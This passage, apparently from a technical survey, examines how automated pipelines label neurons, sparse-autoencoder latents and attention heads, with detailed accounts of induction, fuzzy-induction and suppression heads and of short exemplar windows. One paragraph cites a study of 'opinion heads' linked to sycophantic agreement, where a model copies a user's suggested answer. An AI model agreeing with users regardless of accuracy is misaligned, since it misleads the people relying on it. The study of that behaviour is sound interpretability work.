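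Conversely, a label that describes what activates a neuron may be useless for predicting the neuron's effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests whether GPT-4's labels identify the neurons that matter for a concept. The researchers selected neurons by their labels, replaced their activations with those from another text and checked whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly. On most tasks the effect was about the same as for randomly chosen neurons. Labels about numerical expressions did better than chance, but still much worse than selecting neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept, so the labels had lost causal information that the activations held. Part of the weakness comes from labelling individual neurons, though, since the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

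For some latents, the promoted tokens are a good guide to the effect. When Liu and Deng removed latents whose most promoted tokens form a tight cluster, the logit of the top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing comparison latents active at the same positions changed it by a median of 0.02 to 0.13. But most Gemma latents had no such cluster, and in the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B almost none had one. A latent without a cluster may still have a precise effect on where the next layer's heads attend, and some latents are hard to interpret from either their triggers or their promoted tokens.

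*Circuit Insights* (2025) cites earlier work in which descriptions improved when they took account of both what activates a latent and what it promotes. *ADAG* (2026) uses one prompt to ask what in the preceding text makes a neuron active, and another to ask which continuations it promotes or suppresses, on a scale from −10 to 10.

The copying head promotes the token that followed the earlier occurrence of a repeated word. Separate descriptions of its inputs as "repeated content words" and its outputs as something like "various continuations" could both be accurate and still omit this connection, which is what makes the head a copier.

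### Declining to label some neurons

All of these methods give every component a label, which assumes that every neuron has a well-defined function. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It uses three stages to label neurons in the second-to-last layer of image classifiers.

- **Select.** For each neuron, they divide its 99th-percentile activation by its median activation. If the ratio is below a threshold (10 in the main experiments), they treat the neuron as having no clear preference and leave it out. For the rest, they keep the 20 images that activate the neuron most.
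- **Hypothesize.** They crop each image to the region where the neuron is most active and sort the crops into clusters of similar pictures. CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts match, then picks the two best-fitting concepts for each cluster from a fixed list.
- **Verify.** An image generator draws new pictures of each concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of ordinary images do. Concepts with a below-average rate are discarded.

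One neuron's top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The first had an activation rate of 26 per cent and the second 98 per cent, so the method kept only the second. On ResNet-50, the method's mean activation rate was 86.3 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. This comparison is the basis for the paper's claim that its concepts activate their neurons with about 1.5 times the probability of the previous best.

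The comparison overstates the new method's advantage because its average excludes concepts that failed the test. Without the verification stage, the average was 72.9 per cent, about 1.26 times that of CLIP-Dissect, and even this is raised by excluding neurons with no clear preference. Some of the gain comes from better labels and some from declining to label the hard cases. Declining still helps users who would otherwise trust a wrong label.

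It is less useful for computational roles, because it only counts something visible in a picture as a "function". A neuron that fails the tests gets no label, even though a different kind of label may fit it. A component that is moderately active on almost every input would fail the ratio test even if its role were perfectly regular.

A text version of the verification stage might not reject "surnames" either. The label would fail if the generator wrote a list of different names, because the copying head would not activate. But if the generator wrote a short biography, the text would probably repeat its subject's surname and the label would pass. A decisive test would need sentences that use each surname only once, and someone would have to suspect already that repetition matters to ask for them.

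### Asking the explainer, and labels for search

One reply is that explainers can already write "repeated tokens" if asked. The explainer in Neuronpedia's published notes failed to find a topic, then described an operation (the opening piece of a word and its usual continuation). When the window includes both occurrences of the surname, the examples show the first "Lindqvist" unmarked and the second marked. An explainer that had to say what differs between the two could well identify the repetition.

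But the prompts in *DLM-Scope* and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* ask what the active tokens have in common. The people who rated latents for *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* also had better evidence. Besides the 20 top examples, they saw weaker ones and the tokens each latent promotes. They also saw which earlier tokens contributed most to each latent's activity, which is direct evidence of any copying relation.

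Suggesting repetition to the explainer would not be enough, because most passages repeat some words, and "repeated tokens" would therefore fit the top examples of many components that have nothing to do with copying. The explainer would also need to see passages that repeat words but don't activate the component. The reply is therefore right about what explainers can do, but it implies that the usual question and evidence are inadequate.

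A label that describes only what activates a latent may still be enough for search. Someone who wants to find passages on a subject, or latents that respond to it, doesn't need to know what those latents do next. Paulo and colleagues tested labels in roughly this way, using each as a query and ranking excerpts by similarity to it. The median score was 0.68, compared with 0.51 for random labels.

As a search query, a label that names a subject can even work better than an accurate label that does not. One of their latents had a label about logical operators and conjunctions. A simulator using this label correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, and the label's simulation score was 0.73. The same label scored 0.43 as a query, worse than chance, because sentences about installation costs or potato bread do not resemble a sentence about logical operators. Similarly,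 "surnames" might retrieve more of the copying head's news excerpts than "repeated content words" would. But "surnames" would retrieve none of the recipes, and someone searching a database for components that copy would not find the head.

Reusing a search label as an explanation causes problems. In one experiment in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, a language model receives a latent's description and rewrites a document to remove the described feature while keeping everything else the same. If the description were "surnames", the rewriter might replace the names with pronouns. That would also remove the repetitions, so the copying head would become inactive and the result would appear to confirm the wrong label.

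## Components that copy earlier text

The invented "surnames" head was an induction head, one of the best-understood kinds of component in language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition and mechanism that later work starts from. The Anthropic team had first found these heads in two-layer models without MLPs, where it could trace the mechanism through the weights.

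### How an induction head works

Write a text as [A][B] … [A], where A and B stand for any two tokens. An induction head makes B more likely to come next. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completed with "Sally". Here A is "Aunt" and B is "Sally". In the textbook account, two heads in different layers produce the copy:

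1. At "Sally", a previous-token head attends to the position just before and adds a vector to the residual stream that means "the token before this one was Aunt". It does the same at every position, whether or not anything recurs later.
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head computes a query that means "the current token is Aunt". Its QK circuit compares this with what the previous-token head wrote at each earlier position. "Sally" matches, so most of the attention goes there.
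3. The OV circuit reads the token at the attended position and writes a vector that raises the logit of that same token, "Sally".

In symbols, let e(t) be the embedding of token t and P the OV circuit of the previous-token head. Ignoring everything else in the model, the residual stream at position j is e(tⱼ) + P e(tⱼ₋₁). The induction head's score for position j then contains the term

(Q e(tᵢ)) · (K P e(tⱼ₋₁))

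which compares the current token with the token before position j. The head does prefix matching if this term is large when the two tokens are the same and small otherwise. The token at j itself has little influence on where the head attends, but it determines the output: u(t) · O V e(tⱼ) is largest when t is tⱼ. Neither condition mentions a particular token, so the rule can apply to pairs that never occurred in training.

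The mechanism needs two layers because a head's score depends only on the residual streams at two positions. Without an earlier head, the stream at "Sally" contains no information about "Aunt". Olsson and colleagues tested this by making each key a trainable mixture of the key at its own position and the key one position earlier. One-layer models then became much better at using earlier text, an improvement ordinarily seen only in deeper models. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports a similar dependence in small transformers. Previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second appeared at the same point in training, and single-layer models failed the task.

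In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported how much of a real head's effect on loss the textbook rule explains. His group replaced heads' attention scores in two-layer models with idealised ones and compared the resulting loss with the loss after ablation. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 per cent of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attending to the first token of the text and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches recovered about 65 per cent. Adding matches on two tokens, [A][B][C] … [A][B], recovered another 10 percentage points, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

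### The induction score

To find induction heads, researchers run a model on a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. Subject matter and grammar are no help in predicting the second copy, so a head that attends to the right place must be using the repetition. For a string of s tokens, a head's prefix-matching score is

(1/(s − 1)) Σᵢ A(s + i, i + 1), with i running from 1 to s − 1

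This is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first. With s = 3, the text is r₁ r₂ r₃ r₁ r₂, and the score averages the attention from the fourth token to the second and from the fifth to the third. If those weights are 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. In practice the string usually has 50 tokens, according to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025). In *HeadVis* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's tool for inspecting attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues average the same kind of attention over ordinary text and call the result the induction score.

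Both versions measure only the QK circuit. Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires copying, meaning that the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Some heads meet only one requirement. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a billion-parameter model and examined the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Two of them made the correct token less likely (see the section below on heads that suppress predictions), so a label based on attention alone would get their effect backwards. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that only seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed thresholds for both matching and copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces components back to the training examples that shaped them, found that a score based only on the QK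 circuit was worse at identifying the examples that promote induction.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), by contrast, treats a high prefix-matching score as enough to identify an induction head. It cites pruning experiments in which copying ability seemed to be spread across nearly all heads, so a copying score would not cleanly separate induction heads from the rest. This is a reasonable argument for using attention to find candidates, but it does not justify labelling every candidate as a copier.

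Copying scores can also miss relevant heads. One of Olsson and colleagues' heads, in layer 7 of a 40-layer model, helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word to be translated next. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85, but its copying score was only 0.20. The team guessed that later layers had to process its output further, which a measure of direct effects on the logits would miss.

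Tests on random strings also miss any behaviour that depends on meaning. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* identifies ten "opinion heads", which become active in response to a cue naming a particular answer. On random tokens, all ten scored no better than chance at copying, so they are not induction heads in the strict sense. They could still copy an answer that a user has suggested, because random tokens contain no opinions.

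### Copying when there is more than one match

In ordinary text, a token such as "the", "San" or "New" is often followed by different tokens in different places, so a rule that copies what came next earlier in the text must also specify which occurrence to copy from. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this case in Qwen2.5 models and finds induction heads whose attention adapts to the context. When the researchers ablated all the induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic sequences at chance level. Ablating the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

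Longer matches usually get more weight. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that the standard circuit can score every earlier context by the positions at which it agrees with the current one, even if those positions are not adjacent. Each context's weight grows exponentially with the overlap. If every matching position added 1 to the attention score, a context that matched at three positions would have e², or about 7.4, times the weight of one that matched at one. Textbook copying is the limiting case in which the best match gets all the attention. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* distinguishes seemingly redundant induction heads by whether they specialise in matching long or short prefixes.

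Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured how common such behaviour is across all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using passages from four novels. In 107 heads, attention strongly favoured the token after a one-token match, and in 101 of these the preference grew with the length of the match. Thirteen heads in layers 15 to 22 contributed most to predicting the next token by copying from an earlier occurrence of the current one. A rule that chose the occurrence preceded by the longest matching run agreed with these heads only about half the time.

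The census also gives reason to doubt that a single label can describe a head. Oskin sorted attention into twelve operations, after excluding the large share that goes to "sink" tokens, such as the start of the text, when a head has little to contribute. The median head's main operation accounted for 23 per cent of its remaining attention, and only one head came close to performing a single operation. Induction and copying together accounted for about 6 per cent of non-sink attention. However, these shares don't measure a head's effect on the output, which can be large in the few places where it copies. The label "copies what followed the current word" could accurately describe a head's most useful contribution and still leave out most of its attention.

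Two further results support labels that describe the operation without specifying the content. In a model that handles both speech and text, prefix-matching scores were distributed similarly across heads for both kinds of token, although their strength varied (*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026)). *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how poorly their attention can be predicted from the types of token present and how often they occur together. Three induction heads were among the twenty least predictable, while the previous-token heads that feed them were among the most predictable. A list of the tokens on which an induction head is active is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour.

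### Matching by sound

Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in the early layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely, which they call fuzzy induction. One fuzzy induction head was highly active on the word "gleam", which had not occurred earlier in the text. Both of the word's tokens attended to the line break after "dream".

To explain the attention from the second token, the researchers used a method that Kamath and colleagues had described the year before. It approximates the residual stream at each position as a sum of latents, here from a relative of the SAE with 10 million of them. If the current position is Σ aₘfₘ and the attended position is Σ bₙgₙ, the attention score is, apart from bias and error terms,

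Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (Q fₘ) · (K gₙ)

Each pair of latents contributes one term, and sorting the terms shows which pairs matter most. The top pair for a literal copy would be "the current token is X" and "the token after X". The top pair for "gleam" was an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound.

A similar breakdown of the OV circuit gave the usual result for an induction head. At the attended position, the head read a latent meaning "the current token is a line break" and wrote one meaning "say a line break". The sound match affected only where the head attended. The same head also copied literally in that text, where the "'m" of a later "I'm" attended to the token that had followed an earlier "I'm".

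The team found other fuzzy heads that match words across languages, pair antonyms, pair "aunt" with "uncle", or pair the first items of two lists. These are individual examples, and the paper doesn't measure how much of the poetry head's activity depends on sound.

A standard pipeline would probably label the poetry head "rhyming words at the ends of lines". Methods made for attention heads could produce a different error. Feldhus and Kopf describe a method that starts with a neuron that predicts a particular token. It collects prompts that strongly activate the neuron, finds which heads are responsible and then explains those heads. If the neuron predicted line breaks, the resulting label might be about line breaks, which are only one of the things this head copies.

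### The answer selection head

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 when the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The model correctly answered "B", the label for 1945. A small group of attention heads attended from the end of the prompt to the tokens of the correct option. The important latent on the key side represented "correct answer", and the one on the query side represented that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" latent on option B and added it to another option, the model's answer changed.

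Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads on general text and redescribed it as helping to repeat earlier material by identifying what is about to come up. On the earlier evidence, "selects the correct answer to a multiple-choice question" looks like a good functional label, but they found no multiple-choice questions among the head's top examples on general text. The head was active in a function that classified sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers, among other places. In the examples they analysed, the OV circuit always copied content stored at the attended position. The QK circuit matched latents for content that the model had marked as relevant with latents for being about to produce such content.

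This could be one behaviour or many that only resemble each other. Each case involves different latents, and the query latent for multiple-choice questions never occurs together with the key latent for sentiment. The team therefore looked at virtual weights, which use only a head's weights to describe how it would treat latents, including those that never occur together. They multiplied the "correct answer" latent's vector by the head's key matrix, did the same with other latents, and checked which results pointed in nearly the same direction.

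Two vectors at right angles in the residual stream can still coincide after this step. For example, a key matrix with the single row (1, 1) turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the number 1, so a query that matches one matches the other equally well. In the answer selection head, the latents closest to "correct answer" after this step were other latents for relevant content, although they were nearly at right angles to it in the residual stream. The query side showed the same pattern. This suggests the head applies one rule to all of them. In the line width head, which a later section covers, the same analysis of a latent for years found only other latents about years.

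Luger and colleagues say their "best guess" is that the head has a single behaviour. They are unsure because they had examined only a handful of examples and had no description of the head precise enough to check against the rest of the data. The lack of a precise description is the more serious problem, because "content marked as relevant" is nearly as vague as "the particular thing under discussion", the candidate label for the context-binding latents. Almost anything that a text later repeats was relevant in some sense, so a usable label would have to define in advance which content counts.

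The table gives a plausible concept label and a functional label for each head. The labels are illustrations, not the output of a pipeline. Square brackets mark where the copied content goes.

| Head | Concept label | Functional label |
|---|---|---|
| Literal induction head | "surnames" | when a token recurs, promotes [the token that followed it earlier] |
| Fuzzy induction head | "rhyming words at the ends of lines" | when a word repeats or rhymes with an earlier one, promotes [the token that followed the earlier word] |
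| Answer selection head | "answers to questions" | when the model is about to repeat content marked as relevant, promotes [the content stored at the marked position] |

### When the matching rule is semantic

"Rhymes with" and "marked as relevant" are concepts, or close to it. But if matching on concepts disqualified a head from being computational, even the "Aunt Sally" example would be excluded. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the heads that copied "Sally" matched partly on a latent for names of aunts and uncles, and they also tended to attend to names in general. Removing the aunt-and-uncle latent from the key side stopped the copying entirely, and the model suggested generic names for an aunt instead. The earlier step also used meaning, since the heads that carried "Aunt" to the "Sally" position matched latents for first names with latents for titles that precede names.

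Literal and semantic matching can work together. When the prompt contained "Aunt Mary Sue", a later "Aunt Mary" led to "Sue" through two separate matches, one between "Mary" and "the token after Mary", and one between aunt-and-uncle latents on both sides. So a head that uses meaning to decide where to attend can still count as a component that copies earlier text.

It is more useful to ask whether the copied content varies. The swap test from earlier can check this if one changes only what follows the tokens that determine the match. For the literal head, replacing "Sally" with "Polly" should redirect the boost to "Polly". For the poetry head, one could replace the line break after "dream" with a comma. If "gleam" then promoted a comma, the head would be applying a general copying rule to a match by sound. If the head's attention disappeared, then for rhymes the slot would only ever contain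 a line break, and "predicts the line break after a rhyme" would be the better label. This second outcome is a real possibility because the important latent on the key side was specifically for a line break after an "ee" sound. Luger and colleagues do not report such a test.

The best evidence that components can copy varied content by a semantic rule comes from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. To find concept induction heads, the researchers used repeated text containing words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output just before the second "waxwing" and inserted it while the model processed text with no earlier "waxwing". If this made "ax" more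 likely once "w" had appeared, the head had probably supplied the whole word, not just its first token. Heads that scored well on this test tended to attend to the last token of a word, whereas token induction heads attended to the next token to be copied. Few heads ranked highly for both kinds of copying.

Ablating the two groups also had different effects. With 32 token induction heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Ablating concept induction heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left verbatim copying intact. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token induction heads gave mixed results.

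The researchers then took the outputs of the top 80 concept induction heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", so these heads supplied the meaning while other components determined the language. Inserting the outputs of function vector heads, which carry the task that the prompt demonstrates, instead changed the language and kept the word's meaning.

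Concept induction heads promote a meaning each time they copy, but that meaning changes with the passage. A concept label would have to list a large part of the dictionary, while "promotes [the meaning of the next word in the passage being copied]" covers every case. These heads are as computational as literal induction heads, judged by how much better an operation describes them than a list of subjects would. The answer selection head probably belongs in the same group, but this is less certain. If "marked as relevant" turned out to cover only a few kinds of text, a list of those kinds would predict the head's behaviour about as well as the operation does.

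### Copying and in-context learning

Some descriptions of induction heads also cover the ability that the operation supports. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including fuzzy ones, might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions using earlier parts of the prompt. In small models without MLPs, ablating the heads removed almost all in-context learning. They described their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

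Şahin and colleagues tested part of this idea by excluding from a model's training objective every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. These made up 31.7 per cent of the training tokens, and excluding them reduced how much training rewarded copying. The model's accuracy at repeating random strings was 66 per cent lower than an ordinary model's, and only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Excluding the same number of random positions had almost no effect on copying over the first 5,000 training steps.

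On 34 tasks that require an answer not copied from the prompt, such as giving a country's capital after a few examples, the two models scored about the same, at 19.5 and 20.6 per cent. When the researchers removed examples that happened to share the correct answer, the model trained to copy less did better, scoring 22.1 per cent compared with 15.1 for the other. The main comparison used only one training run of each model, and many of the tasks were hard for both.

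*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that induction heads and function vector heads are mostly different heads, although heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other. A label such as "learns from examples in the prompt" would therefore be too broad for an induction head. The label "promotes [the token that followed earlier]" describes only what the repeated-string tests measure.

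## Short text windows and triggers that lie outside them

The functional labels for copying heads all refer to something earlier in the text. An explainer can write such a label only if the exemplars include that earlier text, but most pipelines use short windows, which may omit it.

### Window lengths in published pipelines

The GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL came from 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens (roughly 50 English words) each. Later pipelines often use two lengths, a longer one for running the model and a shorter one for the exemplars. Paulo and colleagues ran their models on 256 tokens at a time but gave the explainer exemplars of only 32 tokens. *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation of their Delphi library, describes the same two steps of storing activations from 256-token sequences and then cutting windows from them.

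Neuronpedia lists 128-token prompts for its pages on a set of SAE latents in GPT-2 Small, and its *np_max-act-logits* method gives the explainer 24-token excerpts. The SAE behind those pages also has a short context, listed as 64 tokens, compared with 1,024 for the Gemma SAEs that Paulo and colleagues labelled.

### Short runs and short exemplars

Running the model on short texts causes a different fault from cropping the exemplars afterwards, because it prevents some behaviour from occurring at all, and no later step can recover it. If the model processes only 64 tokens at a time, a component can't respond to something 200 tokens back. It stays inactive, or it activates for some nearer reason and the label describes only that reason.

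If the model processes 256 tokens and the pipeline then crops them to 32, the behaviour does occur, but the excerpt given to the explainer may show the effect without its cause. Suppose a news report introduces "Lindqvist" in its first sentence and repeats the name 100 tokens later, where a copying head is active. The excerpt around the second "Lindqvist" leaves out the first, so the explainer could reasonably label the head "surnames".

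Paulo and colleagues measured part of the first fault by counting the latents in the larger Gemma SAE that never activated. The share was 15 per cent in their 256-token runs and 5 per cent at 1,024 tokens. But it was only 1 per cent when they kept the 256-token runs and switched to the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAE's training data. So nearly all of the SAE's latents can activate within 256 tokens, given the right text. These figures don't show how many latents also respond to distant triggers, because a latent counts as active even if it activates only once, on a nearby trigger.

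### How often the earlier token is visible

Suppose a component's activity depends on an earlier token, its antecedent, which is d tokens before the active token. The window has W tokens, and the active token is equally likely to be at any position p from 1 to W. The antecedent is at p − d, so it falls inside the window only if p is greater than d. That holds for W − d of the W positions:

P(visible) = (W − d)/W if d is less than W, and 0 otherwise

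| Distance to the antecedent | 64-token window | 32-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 75% | 50% |
| 48 tokens | 25% | 0% |
| 200 tokens | 0% | 0% |

If a component's antecedents were split equally between these three distances, about 13 of 40 exemplars would include the antecedent with 64-token windows, and about 7 with 32-token windows. Paulo and colleagues asked in their prompt for features common to the exemplars, and a relation visible in only 7 of 40 is easy to dismiss as a coincidence.

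The same formula applies to the text the model runs on. In a 256-token run, only 56 positions, or 22 per cent, have a token 200 places before them.

The result also depends on where the window is placed. A 24-token excerpt centred on the active token includes only about 12 tokens before it, so an antecedent 16 tokens back is never visible. A 32-token window ending at the active token would always include it. Ending the window there excludes no possible trigger, because activations in these models cannot depend on later tokens. However, it removes evidence about the component's effect, because the component often helps to predict the next token. One Neuronpedia explainer used the tokens after the active one to identify a latent that was active on the openings of famous titles, such as "Silence" before "of".

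### Why a good score may not help

Paulo and colleagues left latents that are active over longer contexts for future work, because longer examples would have required them to show fewer examples or use a much more powerful explainer. They also argued that bad labels are easy to filter out when scoring is cheap to run.

The filter is less reliable if the scoring windows are also short. The Delphi library takes its labelling and scoring windows from the same set of cropped texts. A scorer might receive a 32-token window that contains the second "Lindqvist" but not the first. With the label "surnames", it correctly predicts that the head is active. With the label "content words that occurred earlier", it finds no earlier occurrence and wrongly predicts that the head is inactive, so "surnames" scores better on such windows even though it is the wrong label.

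This affects how to interpret the team's finding that exemplar length made no significant difference to the scores. Most latents may have nearby triggers, but the reported scores are medians, which would barely change if only a minority of latents needed more text.

### Evidence of dependence on context

Short windows don't make it harder to label components that respond to a token wherever it appears. In its July 2024 post, EleutherAI looked for such latents in a sample of 1,000 from GPT-2. It took latents that were active mainly on 20 or fewer distinct tokens, placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones, and checked whether the latent was still active. A substantial share of latents in the early layers passed this test. In a separate test, a model wrote new texts from the labels, and for a significant fraction of labels, none of the texts activated the latent. EleutherAI suggested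 missing context as one explanation.

Some components depend on context but have no single trigger. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) finds first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond to general properties of the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. These neurons get this information from heads whose attention is spread broadly and depends little on content. For such a head, the denominator of the softmax stays close to its average, so the paper estimates it once from a sample text and treats it as fixed. The head's output is then a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens, and the outputs of several heads can be added together. Researchers can use the combined sum to find context-sensitive neurons from the model's weights.

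The visibility formula doesn't apply to such a neuron, because there is no single distance d. Each British spelling in the text, such as "colour", might raise its activation slightly. A 32-token exemplar could easily contain no word that the two varieties spell differently.

### Autoencoders trained on attention outputs

Because only attention moves information between positions, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* trains SAEs on what a layer's heads collect, just before the matrix O writes it to the residual stream. The researchers judged about 80 per cent of the latents they sampled in GPT-2 Small to be interpretable. Three families recurred in every model they studied:

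- induction latents, such as "'board' is next by induction"
- local context latents, such as one for "the current sentence is a question", which promotes a question mark
- high-level context latents, such as one for text about pets

For each latent, the team could calculate which earlier tokens contributed to its activation. If one treats the attention weights as fixed, the latent's activation, before its threshold, is a sum with one term per position. For a single head the sum is

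Σⱼ A(i,j) · (r · V x(j))

where r is the part of the latent's encoder weights that applies to that head. The positions with the largest terms are the ones that supplied the content, however far back they are.

The researchers also tested the "board" label without any exemplar window. They wrote a simple check for texts in which some token was followed by "board" and then occurred again. The latent closely matched this check at all but its weakest activations. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the pattern held but the latent was inactive. "Board" was not a sensible prediction in these places, often because a stronger repetition pointed to a different token.

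This calculation shows where the content came from but not why the head attended there, and the paper leaves the QK circuits unexplained. Another drawback is that each latent writes one fixed vector, so general copying is divided among hundreds of latents, each for a different next token. Luger and colleagues suggest that behaviours of this sort may be better understood as single units. On its own, the "board" latent looks like a concept with a condition attached, and one has to compare it with the rest of its family to see the operation.

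### The same-set suppression head

Luger and colleagues studied an attention head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose trigger would be hard to find even in a complete text. They listed the tokens with the most attention on the query side and on the key side. Both lists contained mostly place names, with some people and teams. A standard pipeline could easily have labelled the head "places".

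In one text, the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd". This was puzzling because the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. The researchers then wrote sentences with one item that did not belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. It also attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in the list.

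To test the pattern, they generated 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", in which four of the cities were in that country and one was not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. A head that attended to the cities at random would do this about 20 per cent of the time.

The head's QK circuit explains the result. The researchers computed the head's query vector for each country and its key vector for each city, then subtracted the average country query from each query and the average city key from each key. They compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A country's query had a mean similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities elsewhere.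 Countries and their own cities had a mean similarity of +0.17 in the residual stream, before the Q and K matrices were applied, so these matrices reverse the sign of the similarity.

The foreign city gets the most attention because the head lowers the scores of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that the country's own four cities each have an attention score of −2 and the foreign city has a score of 0. The softmax over these five would give 65 per cent of the attention to the foreign city and about 9 per cent to each of the others. The head suppresses attention between members of the same set, which is different from making a predicted token less likely. Luger and colleagues do not report what the head writes once it attends, so even an accurate description of its trigger would be only half of a functional label.

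The pattern was less clear in ordinary text. Some of the head's top examples were not about places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does.

In one example that seemed to make no sense, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". When the researchers broke the attention score down into pairs of latents, the most important pair was an Ivory Coast latent at "Ivory" and a Zambian latent at "a". The passage described a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country it mentioned.

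Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10, and the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. These results support the idea that the head suppresses attention between things that belong together, but they do not fully explain the original 0.87, since most other foreign countries produced far lower values. The direction also differs from the city sentences, in which the head attends to the item that does not fit rather than from it.

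The Zambian latent at the word "a" came from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit organisation and the only earlier word connected with Zambia. An earlier head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and wrote Zambian latents into the residual stream at "a", where the later head read them.

A longer window would not reveal this, because nothing in the text shows that "a" now carries information about Zambia. The window might include "chikumbuso", and a knowledgeable explainer might notice that Ivory Coast does not fit the passage, but even an explainer that saw every word would have no reason to connect "Ivory" with "a".

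### Remedies and their costs

Lengthening the windows from 32 tokens to 256 would increase the text in forty exemplars from 1,280 tokens to 10,240. If the cost of labelling rose in proportion, a million labels would cost about $1,600 instead of $200. That is still less than the $5,880 that detection scoring of a million latents would cost at the prices Paulo and colleagues give.

The effect on the labels could be a bigger problem. Long passages contain many irrelevant repetitions, and EleutherAI found in 2024 that giving explainers more information made them focus on extraneous details and write vague labels. The added information was about activations and promoted tokens, though, not more text, and newer explainers may do better. A limit of 1,280 tokens would fit only five exemplars of 256 tokens.

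A pipeline could reserve longer windows for the latents that need them. To identify these latents, it could rerun the model on each cropped exemplar alone. If the latent is still active, the crop contains enough to trigger it. If not, something outside the crop probably mattered, although cropping also changes the token's position, which can itself affect activations. For 131,000 latents with 40 exemplars each, the test would process about 168 million tokens, 17 times as many as the original run.

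Neither approach helps if the antecedent lies beyond the original run. Luger and colleagues note that heads that often attend over long distances have been studied less. They call for work on long transcripts, such as studies of how instructions at the start of a conversation guide a model throughout it.

A pipeline can show the active token and the earlier token that contributed most, with a few words around each. This takes about the same space whether the two are 20 or 2,000 tokens apart. For attention heads, much of the necessary data is already public. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*.

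For the copying head, the pair would be the second "Lindqvist" and the first "said", and the words around "said" would show the repetition. No single pair would explain the neuron for Commonwealth English, because its evidence is spread across the text. In the Ivory Coast case, the pair is "Ivory" and "a", but that pairing is what needs explaining. Neurons and residual-stream latents do not attend to anything, so someone must first find the heads that supply their input.

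Changing an earlier token and running the model again tests whether that token matters. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* does this for two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. The researchers took real texts of the form [A][B][C] … [A][B] and replaced the first A with a random token, so that only B still matched. One head's average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05, so it needs a match of at least two tokens. The other head does not, since its average attention to C remained at 0.43.

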